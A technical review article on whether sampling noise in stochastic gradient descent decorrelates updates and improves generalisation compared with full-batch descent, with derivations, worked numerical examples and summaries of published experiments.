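# Sampling noise in stochastic gradient descent: whether it decorrelates updates, and its effect on generalisation compared with full-batch descent

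## How full-batch and mini-batch descent differ

Almost all neural networks are trained with gradient descent. A network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a loss function measures how wrong its predictions are. Each step of gradient descent computes the direction of change in the weights that would lower the loss fastest, then moves the weights slightly in that direction. Full-batch descent (GD) computes the direction from every example in the training set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch, perhaps 128 examples out of 50,000, so it can take hundreds of inexact steps with the computation GD needs for one exact step.

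SGD needs less computation per update than GD, which explains why people use it but not why networks trained with it often predict better on new data. In the workshop paper *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, Roberts (2018) argued that SGD overfits less because it decorrelates nearby updates. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that new examples do not share. Other researchers attribute SGD's advantage to the size or number of its steps, and some doubt that the advantage remains in a fair comparison with GD. Whether Roberts is right depends on what "decorrelates" means and on which version of GD is compared with SGD.

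### One update rule, two batch sizes

Write θ for the list of all the weights, N for the number of training examples, and gᵢ(θ) for the gradient of the loss on example i. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss on that example rises as the weight increases. GD averages these lists over the whole training set and moves the weights the opposite way:

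θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ḡ(θₜ), where ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N.

The number η is the step size, also known as the learning rate. SGD follows the same rule with a different average:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ĝ(θₜ), where ĝ is the mean of gᵢ over a random batch of B examples.

When the batch size B equals the dataset size N, SGD becomes GD. GD is therefore one end of a range of batch sizes, and most experiments on the subject compare sizes within that range.

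An epoch is one pass through the training set, which takes m = N/B steps. The standard example, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes for training. An epoch takes 390 steps at B = 128, with 80 images left over, and one step at full batch.

Most practical training also uses momentum. The algorithm keeps a running total v of past gradients, shrinks it at each step by a factor β between 0 and 1, and moves along the total:

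vₜ₊₁ = β · vₜ + ĝ(θₜ), then θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · vₜ₊₁.

With momentum coefficient β, each mini-batch gradient moves the weights by η times itself immediately, by ηβ times itself at the next step, by ηβ² times itself at the one after, and so on. These contributions add up to η/(1 − β), the effective step size. With β = 0.9, a common choice, the effective step size is 10η, so each gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would with the same η and no momentum.

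Mini-batch descent can sample its batches with or without replacement. With replacement, the algorithm draws every batch from the whole training set, so one example may appear in two consecutive batches while another goes unused for several epochs. Without replacement, the algorithm shuffles the training set, cuts it into batches, and uses each example once before shuffling again. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) points out that the earlier batches in an epoch therefore determine the last one, which must contain the remaining examples. Theorists tend to assume sampling with replacement because it makes batches independent, but practitioners mostly sample without it.

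### Sampling noise

Sampling noise is the difference ĝ − ḡ between the mini-batch gradient and the full-batch gradient at the same weights. An SGD step is therefore a GD step plus this noise scaled by the learning rate η. *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) uses this decomposition. Every example has the same chance of selection, so the noise averages to zero over all possible batches. Its typical size depends on how much the per-example gradients differ.

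The gradient covariance Σ measures how gradients differ across examples. It is a square matrix with a row and a column for each weight. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one weight's gradient across examples, and each off-diagonal entry measures how the gradients for two weights vary together. The sum of the diagonal entries, the trace tr Σ, is the total variance.

How much of Σ survives in a batch average depends on whether a batch can contain the same example twice. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, derive both cases exactly:

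- If the B draws are independent, so that repeats can occur, the covariance of the noise is Σ/B.
- If the B examples are all different, it is (N − B)/(N − 1) · Σ/B.

*Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zantedeschi and Muthuraman, 2026) gives a short proof of the formula for distinct examples in survey-sampling terms. Let Iᵢ equal 1 if example i is in the batch and 0 if not. The noise is then the sum of Iᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ), divided by B. Each Iᵢ has variance (B/N)(1 − B/N). Two different indicators have a slightly negative covariance, −1/(N − 1) times that variance, because one example's place in the batch leaves one fewer for the others. The deviations gᵢ − ḡ sum to zero, so in the expanded square the cross terms sum to minus the squared terms. Collecting terms gives the factor (N − B)/(N − 1).

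For one weight and four examples with gradients 1, 3, 5 and 7, the mean gradient is 4 and the variance Σ is 5. The six possible pairs of distinct examples have means 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6. The variance of these means is 5/3, which matches the formula, (4 − 2)/(4 − 1) · 5/2 = 5/3. A batch of all four examples always has mean 4, so the noise is zero. Four independent draws usually repeat some example and miss another, and their mean still has variance 5/4. The noise therefore vanishes at B = N only when the examples in the batch are distinct, as they are in standard GD.

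The correction for sampling without replacement hardly matters at commonly used batch sizes. On CIFAR-10, the factor is about 0.997 at B = 128, so the noise covariance is very close to Σ/B. The factor falls to 0.92 at B = 4,096, to one half when the batch is half the training set, and to zero when it is the full set. When the correction is negligible, the variance is inversely proportional to B, so a batch four times as large halves the typical size of the noise.

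The noise is large compared with the average step. In the image-classification experiments in *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017), the standard deviation of the steps was typically orders of magnitude larger. The noise also varies, because Σ depends on the current weights. Ziyin and colleagues show that Σ vanishes wherever the training loss is exactly zero. If the loss cannot be negative, every example's loss is at its minimum there, so every gᵢ is zero.

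The analysis so far treats the training set as fixed. But the training set is itself a sample from a larger population, so even GD is noisy relative to that population. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman distinguish the two cases. For batches drawn from a fixed training set, the covariance includes the factor that shrinks to zero at B = N. Averaging over the choice of training set as well gives a covariance of Σ/B at every batch size, which is Σ/N for GD. Roberts's argument uses the averages over training sets, and much of the later disagreement comes from that choice.

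### Training loss, test loss and the shape of the loss

Full-batch and mini-batch descent are both used to reduce the training loss, which is the average loss on the training examples. The test loss is the average loss on examples not used in training, and it estimates the loss on the whole population. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. For example, a classifier with a loss of 0.05 on its 50,000 training images and 0.30 on 10,000 new images has a generalisation gap of 0.25.

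A model can have a small generalization gap and still perform poorly. For example, a classifier that has learned nothing has the same poor loss on the training and test sets, so its gap is zero. Experiments also tend to report test accuracy, the share of new examples classified correctly, instead of test loss, and the two don't always improve together. Hoffer and colleagues use "generalization gap" to mean the accuracy a model loses when trained with large batches instead of small ones.

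The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how the loss curves around the current weights. For two weights and the loss 5θ₁² + ½θ₂², the Hessian has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the most steeply curved direction. In this example it is 10.

Sharpness limits the step size. In the example, a GD step multiplies θ₁ by 1 − 10η. Below η = 0.2, that factor lies between −1 and 1, so θ₁ converges to the minimum. Above 0.2, each step overshoots by more than the last. For any bowl-shaped quadratic loss, the limit is 2 divided by the sharpness. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, expect the best initial step size for GD to lie just under this limit. In a real network, the sharpness and therefore the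 limit change during training.

### Lowering the training loss and doing well on new data

Arguments about SGD often conflate how fast an algorithm lowers the training loss with how well the trained model does on new data.

Noise mostly makes it harder to reduce the training loss. Smith and colleagues point out that the standard convergence guarantees for convex (bowl-shaped) losses predict a lower training loss from larger batches when the number of steps is the same. The advantage of a small batch is that each step takes less computation. In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) measured how many steps a network needs to reach a target error, across six families of network and seven data sets, tuning the training settings separately for every batch size. At first, increasing the batch size cut the number of steps in proportion,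 but the savings shrank until a larger batch saved no steps at all. Past that point the extra examples are wasted computation, which alone would be reason enough to prefer SGD to GD but doesn't show whether noise makes the finished model better.

Smith and colleagues trace the belief that sampling noise improves generalisation to Heskes and Kappen in 1993 and to Yann LeCun and colleagues, who suggested in their 1998 guide *Efficient BackProp* that single-example batches can lead to better solutions because noisy updates may escape from local minima, points where every small change raises the loss. Taken literally, this is an argument about the training loss, which stays too high if training gets stuck in a poor local minimum. LeCun and colleagues also conceded, as Shallue and colleagues note, that people usually stop training long before they reach a local minimum. Yet Hoffer and colleagues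 also credit the guide with the observation that networks trained with large batches generalise less well. Interest revived after Keskar and colleagues reported in 2016 that large-batch training gives lower test accuracy even when it runs until it stops improving.

### Three ways to compare batch sizes

A comparison between SGD and GD must hold something equal, and the result depends largely on what that is. Smith and colleagues list three compute budgets, which are as follows for CIFAR-10, starting from 200 epochs at B = 128.

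| Budget | SGD, B = 128 | GD, B = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal epochs | 200 epochs, about 78,000 steps | 200 epochs, 200 steps |
| Equal steps | 78,000 steps, 200 epochs | 78,000 steps, 78,000 epochs |
| Unlimited | until test performance stops improving | until test performance stops improving |

With equal epochs, both methods compute about 10 million per-example gradients, but GD updates the weights 200 times and SGD updates them 78,000 times. If GD then does worse, the cause may be the absence of noise, or GD may have taken too few steps. Training both for the same number of steps rules out the second explanation, but GD then computes 3.9 billion per-example gradients, 390 times as many as SGD. Few people have run that comparison.

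Neither an epoch budget nor a step budget is fair in general. Epochs matter when total computation is the limit, while steps matter when there are enough processors to handle a large batch in parallel. Shallue and colleagues observe that the time per step is then nearly the same over a range of batch sizes. Unlimited training might best show what each method can achieve, but it is hard to carry out. Even on MNIST, a small and easy set of handwritten digits, Shallue and colleagues needed millions of steps at small batch sizes, or thousands of epochs at large ones, before performance levelled off. Each combination of settings took more than 25 hours.

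The step size complicates all three budgets. An η that suits a batch of 128 may not suit a batch of 50,000, but many experimenters tune η at one batch size and use a rule of thumb for the others, such as multiplying η by the same factor as B. Shallue and colleagues warn that this favours batch sizes close to the tuned one. For CIFAR-10, the rule would multiply η by about 390 from B = 128 to full batch, while the limit that sharpness sets on a GD step does not grow with batch size.

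## What it means for successive updates to be correlated

Roberts claims that SGD decorrelates nearby updates, but "decorrelates" could refer to the directions of the updates, their sampling noise, or the errors they share because they use the same training set. SGD can reduce one of these correlations without changing another. A plain SGD update is −η times a gradient, so the cosines and correlation coefficients between updates are the same as those between gradients.

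### Whether updates point the same way

The cosine of the angle between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose SGD draws two independent batches at the same weights. Their noises are independent and average to zero, so the expected inner product of the two batch gradients is |ḡ|², the squared length of the full-batch gradient. Noise does make each gradient longer: the expected squared length is |ḡ|² + tr Σ/B. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

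expected cosine ≈ |ḡ|² / (|ḡ|² + tr Σ/B).

If the full-batch gradient ḡ has |ḡ|² = 1 and the per-example gradient covariance Σ has trace 1,000, the cosine similarity between two independent minibatch gradients at the same weights is about 0.01 at batch size B = 10, 0.09 at B = 100 and 0.5 at B = 1,000. Two full-batch gradients at the same weights are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1.

The cosine reaches one half when B equals tr Σ/|ḡ|². McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, call this ratio the gradient noise scale. Other papers use "noise scale" for a different ratio, η/B. McCandlish et al. use theirs to predict the largest batch worth computing, because batches much larger than this have almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch barely improves the step. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, they measured values from 2,000 to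 100,000 in the main phase of training. At B = 256, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.11 for the lowest value and 0.003 for the highest. The ratio tends to grow during training because the full-batch gradient shrinks while the noise does not shrink as fast. Small-batch updates late in training are therefore nearly orthogonal to one another, at least at fixed weights.

Yin, Pananjady and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Diversity*, study the same property of the data from another angle. They define gradient diversity as the sum of the squared lengths of the per-example gradients divided by the squared length of their sum:

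Δ = (|g₁|² + … + |g_N|²) / |g₁ + … + g_N|².

*GIFT* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning models, notes that diversity is 1/N if all N gradients are identical, 1 if they are mutually orthogonal, and more than 1 if the inner products between different gradients add up to a negative number. Multiplying diversity by N gives what Yin and colleagues call the batch-size bound, which equals 1 + tr Σ/|ḡ|², or 1,001 in the example above.

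The bound matters because a mini-batch step applies B gradients from a single point at once, whereas single-example SGD applies them one after another. Yin and colleagues sum the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them, which keeps the step size per example the same at every B. If the gradients are nearly orthogonal, the squared length of the sum grows in proportion to B, about as it would for separate steps. If they are similar, it grows like B², and the combined step overshoots. The expected squared length is exactly 1 + (B − 1)/(batch-size bound) times that of B separate steps. In the example, this factor is 1.01 at B = 10 and 2 at B = 1,000. Yin and colleagues prove, for several classes of convex and non-convex loss, that mini-batch SGD needs at most a constant factor more gradient computations than single-example SGD, as long as B stays within a fixed multiple of the bound.

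They tested this on CIFAR-10 by keeping a random fraction 1/r of the images and copying each one r times, which should lower diversity without changing the size of the training set. As r grew, the loss at B = 512 got worse relative to that at B = 16, with the step size tuned for each batch size.

For convex losses, Yin and colleagues also derive roughly the same upper bound on the generalisation gap for mini-batch SGD as for single-example SGD, if B is below a related threshold. This does not imply that larger batches generalise worse. However, when they trained a network on two versions of CIFAR-10 that differed in a single image, they found that the two resulting models were further apart at larger batch sizes. But gradient diversity describes the data and the model at given weights. SGD does not create it by taking small batches, and as Roberts points out, the analysis does not connect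 it to the difference between the paths of GD and SGD.

### Measured cosines between successive updates

Real updates start from different weights, and this can reverse the sign of the cosine. On a quadratic loss, a GD step multiplies the gradient in a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. In the earlier example with sharpness 10, a step size of 0.15 gives a factor of −0.5, so the next gradient in that direction points backwards. For a quadratic loss with Hessian H and independent batches, the expected inner product of two successive mini-batch gradients is

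|ḡ|² − η(ḡᵀHḡ + tr(HΣ)/B).

The last term comes from the noise. When a step goes too far in a curved direction because of its batch, the next gradient tends to pull the weights back.

In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) measured the cosine between consecutive gradients for VGG-11, a convolutional image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 without momentum. Under GD the cosine turned negative after step 15 and was close to −1 after about step 20. In a longer run it stayed there for 1,500 steps. Under SGD with B = 100 it was much less negative. Larger batches made it more negative, but changing the step size at a fixed batch size had no significant effect. Xing and colleagues conclude that GD bounces between the walls of a valley in the loss, while SGD also moves along the valley. After 40 steps, SGD was about 1.7 from its starting point and GD about 1.4.

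More recent measurements of GD give similar results. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) studies full-batch training with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients. With Adam's momentum turned off, successive gradients in residual, attention and recurrent networks had cosines close to −1 once training reached the largest step size at which it stayed stable. Gradients two steps apart had cosines close to +1, as expected if the weights jump back and forth across a valley. *Feature Learning Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) describes a weaker effect, in which consecutive gradients are similar after small steps and tend towards orthogonal after large ones.

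An experiment in *Momentum-SAM* (2024) separates the effect of moving the weights from the effect of sampling. During training, the cosine between momentum's running total and the new gradient was negative. The experiment also tracked a separate running average of gradients from validation batches, which were never used to update the weights. The cosine between this average and the next fresh validation gradient stayed positive, and with one fixed validation batch throughout, it was close to 1. So a reused batch produces nearly the same gradient at every step, as long as the algorithm is not also moving the weights along that gradient. Full-batch gradient descent, which reuses the whole dataset at every step, does move the weights along it and overshoots.

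SGD therefore does weaken the directional correlation between successive updates, but once GD starts to oscillate, that correlation is negative because successive updates oppose each other. Arguments about how large a batch or step can usefully be depend on this kind of correlation. It is not enough to establish whether the updates are fitting peculiarities of the training set, because both noisy and exact gradients can do that.

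### Whether the noise in one step predicts the noise in the next

For a fixed training set and fixed weights, the sampling noise ĝ − ḡ depends on how SGD draws its batches. When it samples with replacement, the noise in one step is independent of the noise in the next, so their covariance is zero. When it samples without replacement, the batch gradients in an epoch average to the full-batch gradient, so their noises sum to zero and the noise in any one batch is offset by the combined noise in the others.

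The four examples with gradients 1, 3, 5 and 7, split into two batches of two per epoch, show this at its most extreme. If the first batch has mean 2, the second must have mean 6, so the noises are −2 and +2. Averaged over all the ways of splitting the set, each noise has variance 5/3 and the covariance between them is −5/3.

With more batches per epoch, the same compensation is spread over more steps. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the covariance between the noise at two steps h apart, for m steps per epoch and fixed weights. If C is the covariance matrix of the noise in a single step, it is

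- C for h = 0;
- −C · (m − h) / (m(m − 1)) for h from 1 to m;
- zero for larger h.

The factor (m − h)/m is the probability that the two steps fall in the same epoch. If they do, the covariance is −C/(m − 1). Since C = (1/B − 1/N) · C₀, where C₀ is the gradient covariance with N − 1 instead of N in its denominator, this equals −C₀/N for any batch size.

With 1,000 steps per epoch, the correlation between the noises of neighbouring steps is only −0.001. But a given step has 999 correlations on each side, and together they add up to exactly −1, which cancels the step's correlation of +1 with itself. So over many epochs, shuffled noise does not build up as independent noise would.

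Kühn and Rosenow checked the formula on LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 137,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 with B = 50 and momentum 0.9. After 100 epochs, when the network classified every training image correctly, they fixed the step size and recorded the noise at every step for 20 more epochs, or 20,000 steps. A correlation of one in a thousand is hard to detect in a single direction, so they averaged over the 5,000 directions with the largest curvature. The average closely matched the formula even though the weights were still changing. When they sampled with replacement instead, the negative correlation disappeared.

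The effect on the weights depends on curvature. Near a minimum, noise pushes the weights around and the slope of the loss pulls them back. Kühn and Rosenow describe how long a push persists with a correlation time, measured in steps. They find two limits:

- (1 + β)/(ηλ), set by the loss, which pulls the weights back faster in directions of high curvature λ;
- (m/3) · (1 + β)/(1 − β), set by the shuffling and the same for every direction.

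The shorter one applies. With m = 1,000 and β = 0.9, the limit from shuffling is about 6,300 steps, or a little over six epochs. It applies where λ is below 3(1 − β)/(ηm), about 0.43 in this experiment, and only 35 directions had higher curvature. In the other directions, the weights vary less than a theory of independent noise predicts, and their variance is proportional to the curvature instead of constant. The measured variances and correlation times followed this pattern reasonably well, as did those in ResNet-20, a deeper network, though only 400 directions were examined there.

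Kühn and Rosenow calculate that the smaller variance reduces the fluctuation in the loss by 62% over the 5,000 directions, compared with assuming equal variance in all of them. They derive this figure from a quadratic model, in which each direction contributes ½λ times the variance of the weights, rather than from comparing the losses of two training runs. The figure is for the training loss, so it does not show that shuffling improves test performance. The correlation of noise over time matters for comparing shuffled with independent batches, and for how far SGD wanders near a minimum.

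### Sampling error that updates share

Roberts's argument also averages over possible training sets, still at fixed weights, so the full-batch gradient varies too. Two updates are correlated in this sense if they share some of the error that comes from the training set. From here on, Σ is the gradient covariance in the population.

Take two batches, 𝒜 and ℬ, with |𝒜| and |ℬ| examples. The covariance between their mean gradients is an average over all pairs of one example from 𝒜 and one from ℬ. Different examples are independent, so those pairs contribute nothing, while a pair that consists of the same example twice contributes Σ. There are |𝒜∩ℬ| such pairs, one for each shared example, so

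covariance = Σ · |𝒜∩ℬ| / (|𝒜| · |ℬ|).

Roberts uses this formula to compare SGD with GD. For two GD steps, both batches are the whole training set, so the covariance is Σ · N/(N · N) = Σ/N. For two disjoint batches, it is zero.

For SGD with replacement, each of the B examples in one batch has a probability of B/N of appearing in the other, so the batches share B²/N examples on average. Each shared example contributes Σ/B² to the covariance between the two batch gradients, which is therefore Σ/N, exactly the same as for GD. The correlation coefficient is much smaller than for GD, but only because each update has more noise of its own. The variance of a batch gradient is about Σ/B, against Σ/N for GD, so the coefficient falls from 1 to about B/N, which is 0.0026 for a batch of 128 on CIFAR-10.

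Sampling without replacement removes the shared part because the sampling noise is negatively correlated between batches. Each batch gradient is the full-batch gradient plus sampling noise. The full-batch gradient, which every update contains, has covariance Σ/N across training sets. Within an epoch, the noises of two batches have covariance −C₀/N. C₀ averages to Σ over training sets, so the two terms cancel exactly.

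| Two steps at fixed weights | GD | SGD with replacement | SGD without replacement, same epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance from the full-batch gradient | Σ/N | Σ/N | Σ/N |
| Covariance of the sampling noise | 0 | 0 | −Σ/N |
| Total covariance | Σ/N | Σ/N | 0 |
| Variance of each gradient | Σ/N | about Σ/B | Σ/B |
| Correlation coefficient | 1 | about B/N | 0 |

If decorrelation means that updates do not share the errors of the training set, as Roberts's argument requires, then batches must be disjoint as well as small. They are disjoint only within an epoch. Two batches from different epochs share B²/N examples on average, just as they would with replacement, and the covariance of their gradients returns to Σ/N.

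Even within an epoch, zero covariance between updates does not reduce the total error. At fixed weights, the m batch gradients of a shuffled epoch sum to m times the full-batch gradient, as do the gradients from m steps of GD. The sum has variance m²Σ/N in both cases, because SGD's steps are uncorrelated but each has a larger variance than a GD step. Sampling with replacement nearly doubles the variance of the sum. Any advantage that shuffled SGD has over GD in overfitting must therefore come from the weights moving between batches, an effect proportional to η² rather than η.

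## The argument that decorrelated updates reduce overfitting

Roberts published the argument in December 2018 and reposted it almost unchanged in 2021. It starts from a single full-batch update, which on average lowers the training loss more than the test loss. Roberts then compares two updates of GD with two of SGD and finds that GD drifts towards weights where this gap grows faster. The derivation makes no assumptions about the network, uses only Σ and the population mean G of the per-example gradients, and averages over possible training sets.

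### One update

To first order in η, a GD step changes the loss on any set of examples by −η times the inner product of ḡ with that set's own mean gradient. Test examples play no part in ḡ, so for the test set the inner product averages |G|². For the training set it is |ḡ|², which averages |G|² + tr Σ/N, because the average of a square includes the variance. On average, then,

- the test loss changes by −η|G|²;
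- the training loss changes by −η|G|² − η tr Σ/N;
- the generalisation gap grows by η tr Σ/N.

The extra term arises because the training loss is measured on the same examples that determined the step. Each example pulls the weights slightly towards fitting its own peculiarities, which lowers the training loss. The term disappears if the training set is infinitely large or if all examples have the same gradient.

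Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and its loss on an example is ½aθ², where a is 1 for half the population and 3 for the other half. At θ = 1 the mean gradient is 2 and Σ is 1. With a training set of two examples and η = 0.1, the formulas give an average fall of 0.40 in test loss and 0.45 in training loss, so the gap grows by 0.05. The exact averages over the four equally likely training sets are 0.355 and 0.395, so the gap grows by 0.04. The results differ because the formulas omit terms of order η².

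A mini-batch shares all its B examples with the training set, so the overlap term is tr Σ · B/(N · B), which is again tr Σ/N. A first mini-batch step of size η therefore widens the gap by as much as a GD step of size η, at any batch size, and SGD and GD can differ only from the second step onward.

### Two updates

Roberts splits the training set into two halves, 𝒜 and ℬ. SGD takes one step on each, while GD takes two steps on the whole set. The second SGD step uses the gradient at the weights that the first step reached, which is approximately g_ℬ − ηH_ℬ g_𝒜, where H_ℬ is the Hessian of the loss on ℬ. Over two steps the weights move by

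- SGD: −η(g_𝒜 + g_ℬ) + η² H_ℬ g_𝒜
- GD: −2ηḡ + η² Hḡ

with every quantity evaluated at the starting weights. The terms in η are equal because ḡ is the average of g_𝒜 and g_ℬ. The terms in η² differ. In SGD the Hessian and the gradient come from different examples, so they are independent, and their product averages ½∇|G|². In GD both come from the same N examples. Each example's Hessian multiplies its own gradient, and this adds ∇tr Σ/(2N) to the average.

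On average, GD therefore ends at SGD's position plus (η²/2N) · ∇tr Σ. The vector ∇tr Σ points towards weights where the per-example gradients vary more and where, by the first formula, the gap grows faster. SGD decorrelates nearby updates in the sense that the second step's response to the first does not depend on the same examples. In Roberts's restatement of the result as a modified loss, two GD steps on the loss plus η tr Σ/(4N), a quarter of the gap term, match the average of two half-batch SGD steps up to errors of order η³. If Σ were the same at all weights, ∇tr Σ would be zero, so the many analyses that assume constant noise leave out this effect.

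In the one-weight model, two steps from θ = 1 bring GD to 0.645 on average and SGD to 0.640. The difference of 0.005 matches the formula exactly. The modified loss adds 0.0125θ², a standard L2 penalty on the squared size of the weights. Roberts mentions that the effect can take this form in a linear model with quadratic loss and Gaussian inputs.

But the average gap after these two steps is 0.052 for both methods. SGD has the lower test loss, 0.4225 against 0.4289, only because its training loss is lower by the same amount. The drift can slow the gap's growth only from the third step onwards, because tr Σ is now smaller for SGD. The reduction is only about η³|∇tr Σ|²/(2N²) per step, so the benefit has to build up over many steps.

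The penalty is also small when there are only two batches. If tr Σ is 1,000, as in the earlier example, with η = 0.1 and N = 50,000, it adds 0.0005 to the loss. Splitting the epoch into more batches increases the penalty. The whole-epoch formula in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) gives about 0.2 at B = 128.

### What the comparison holds equal

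Roberts compares the methods after two steps each. By then GD has passed over the data twice and computed 2N per-example gradients, while half-batch SGD has passed over it once and computed N. Suppose GD instead takes one step of size 2η, which also computes N gradients and covers the same distance as the SGD epoch to first order. This step moves the weights by −2ηḡ, with no η² term. SGD's update differs from it on average by (η²/2)∇|G|², with no tr Σ term. In the one-weight model, this GD step reaches 0.60, closer to the minimum than SGD's 0.64. The drift that Roberts attributes to GD therefore comes from using the same examples a second time. SGD also reuses its examples from the second epoch onwards, which the two-step calculation does not cover.

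*On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* notes that SGD has the same average drift as full-batch gradient descent if it draws its batches independently instead of splitting the training set into batches.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues derive a similar penalty by keeping the training set fixed and averaging over the order of the batches. For two batches their penalty is η/16 times |g_𝒜 − g_ℬ|², and averaging that over training sets gives Roberts's η tr Σ/(4N) exactly. On a fixed training set, however, the penalty is zero for a network that fits every example perfectly. Smith, Dherin and colleagues point out that, for networks large enough to do this, the modified loss therefore has the same global minima as the original. The penalty can still change which of these minima SGD reaches.

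### Whether the gap formula survives training

The first premise requires the weights to be independent of the training set, which is true only before the first step. Without the averaging, the first-order growth of the gap is η ḡ · (ḡ − g_test), where g_test is the mean gradient on the test set. At a minimum of the training loss, ḡ is zero, so the gap stops growing, but tr Σ stays positive unless every example has zero gradient. The averaged formula therefore fails by the end of training for any network that does not fit its data perfectly.

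Roberts concedes part of this. The mean training and test gradients, G_train and G_test, diverge quickly as a model overfits, which adds η G_train · (G_train − G_test) to the growth of the gap. (The paper prints the difference as G_test − G_train, which contradicts its own formula for one update.) Roberts regards the new term as another important factor in overfitting, but thinks the result about SGD still holds because the tr Σ term remains.

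Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, derived the same expression for the gap and tested it. They measured the ratio of the one-step fall in test loss to the one-step fall in training loss, and compared it with the ratio predicted from the gradient variances. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST by GD with η = 0.001, using ten training sets for each configuration, and varied the size of the training set from 1,000 to 15,000, the width of the network and the share of random labels. Early in training the two ratios were nearly equal. They matched less closely as the networks fitted their data, but were still highly correlated after 2,500 epochs. On CIFAR-10, where the networks used batch normalisation, the match was imperfect from the start. These results support the first premise in the early phase.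 They do not test the second, because the experiments used no mini-batches.

Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, extend the formula to a whole run. They compare a network trained on n examples with copies trained on slightly fewer, and look at the loss on the examples left out. The resulting estimate of the gap obeys

rate of change of the gap = tr Σ̂/(n − 1) − c · gap,

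where Σ̂ is the gradient covariance on the training set and time advances by η with each step. The first term is Roberts's. The second describes how strongly the examples that two networks share pull their losses back together, and it is the counterpart of the term that Roberts concedes. In their measurements on MNIST, c was mostly positive, so this term mostly reduced the gap.

The pull is needed to get the size of the gap right. In linear regression with noise of variance 1 and half as many weights as examples, Yang and Chaudhari's formulas give a tr Σ̂ term that settles at 0.25 and a c that settles at 1/3, so the gap levels off at 0.75. The tr Σ̂ term alone would make the gap grow forever. With both terms, the estimates come close to the measured gaps: 0.052 against 0.045 for a fully connected network trained by GD on 50,000 MNIST images, and 0.429 against 0.416 for one trained by SGD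 on 1,100.

Yang and Chaudhari also find that the first term is the same on average for SGD as for GD, because batches that over-represent the omitted examples balance those that under-represent them. If SGD overfits less, it must do so through c or by reaching weights where the gradients vary less.

### Whether gradient variance tracks overfitting

Roberts reports no experiments, but says it is easy to check that the derivative of tr Σ becomes very large during training. The nearest published measurements are of the variance itself. Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning*, found that it increases during training on common benchmarks and is higher at smaller step sizes. Faghri's thesis, *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), adds that none of these models reached zero training loss and that the variance would fall to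 zero in a larger model trained for long enough. A rising tr Σ is compatible with Roberts's remark but doesn't establish it. The drift depends on how steeply tr Σ changes with the weights, and tr Σ can rise along the training path while being nearly flat in most other directions.

There is better evidence that the variance is related to the gap. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) compared many candidate predictors of generalisation and found the gradient variance near the end of training "surprisingly predictive", with a positive correlation for every type of training setting varied. In *Disparity Between Batches as a Signal for Early Stopping*, Forouzesh and Thiran (2021) stopped training when the distance between two mini-batch gradients, |g_𝒜 − g_ℬ|, began to rise. The square of this distance appears in Roberts's derivation. On a small set of knee scans,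 their method gave a test loss of 0.84 for detecting ligament tears, compared with 0.97 when five-fold cross-validation chose the stopping point.

Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, give a reason not to rely on tr Σ alone. High gradient variance in a flat direction of the loss can harm generalisation, while low variance in a sharp direction may not, so they weight the gradient covariance by the inverse of the Hessian. Across more than 5,000 networks, the weighted measure correlated well with the generalisation gap for networks close to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model, but the correlation disappeared outside that regime.

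All of this concerns tr Σ and overfitting in general, and would still hold if SGD and GD reached weights with the same tr Σ.

### Drift or diffusion

Sampling noise can affect the weights in two ways. It makes them wander at random, which is diffusion, and it shifts their average path, which is drift. Roberts thinks that the drift matters more for generalisation. Before any averaging, the paper's two-step calculation puts the difference between GD's position and SGD's at

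(η²/8) · [∇|g_𝒜 − g_ℬ|² + 4(H_𝒜 g_ℬ − H_ℬ g_𝒜)].

Reversing the order of the two batches changes the sign of the second part, the diffusion, but not the first, the drift. Researchers can compute both for a real network and compare their lengths. Over many epochs, a drift with a steady direction grows in proportion to the number of epochs, while a random term grows in proportion to the square root of that number. If the random part were ten times as long as the drift after one epoch, the drift would overtake it after about 100 epochs.

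Smith, Dherin and colleagues reach a similar view from theory. When batches are independent, the variance of the weights appears at order η and the drift only at order η², which makes diffusion look dominant. With shuffled batches both appear at order η², so they expect the variance to matter less than people usually assume. They also show that running an epoch and then repeating its batches in reverse order cancels the variance at this order. If networks trained this way generalise as well as those trained with ordinary SGD, diffusion is not needed for good generalisation. The analysis assumes that η times the number of steps per epoch is small, which they call an extreme approximation. At B = 128 and η = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, that product is 39.

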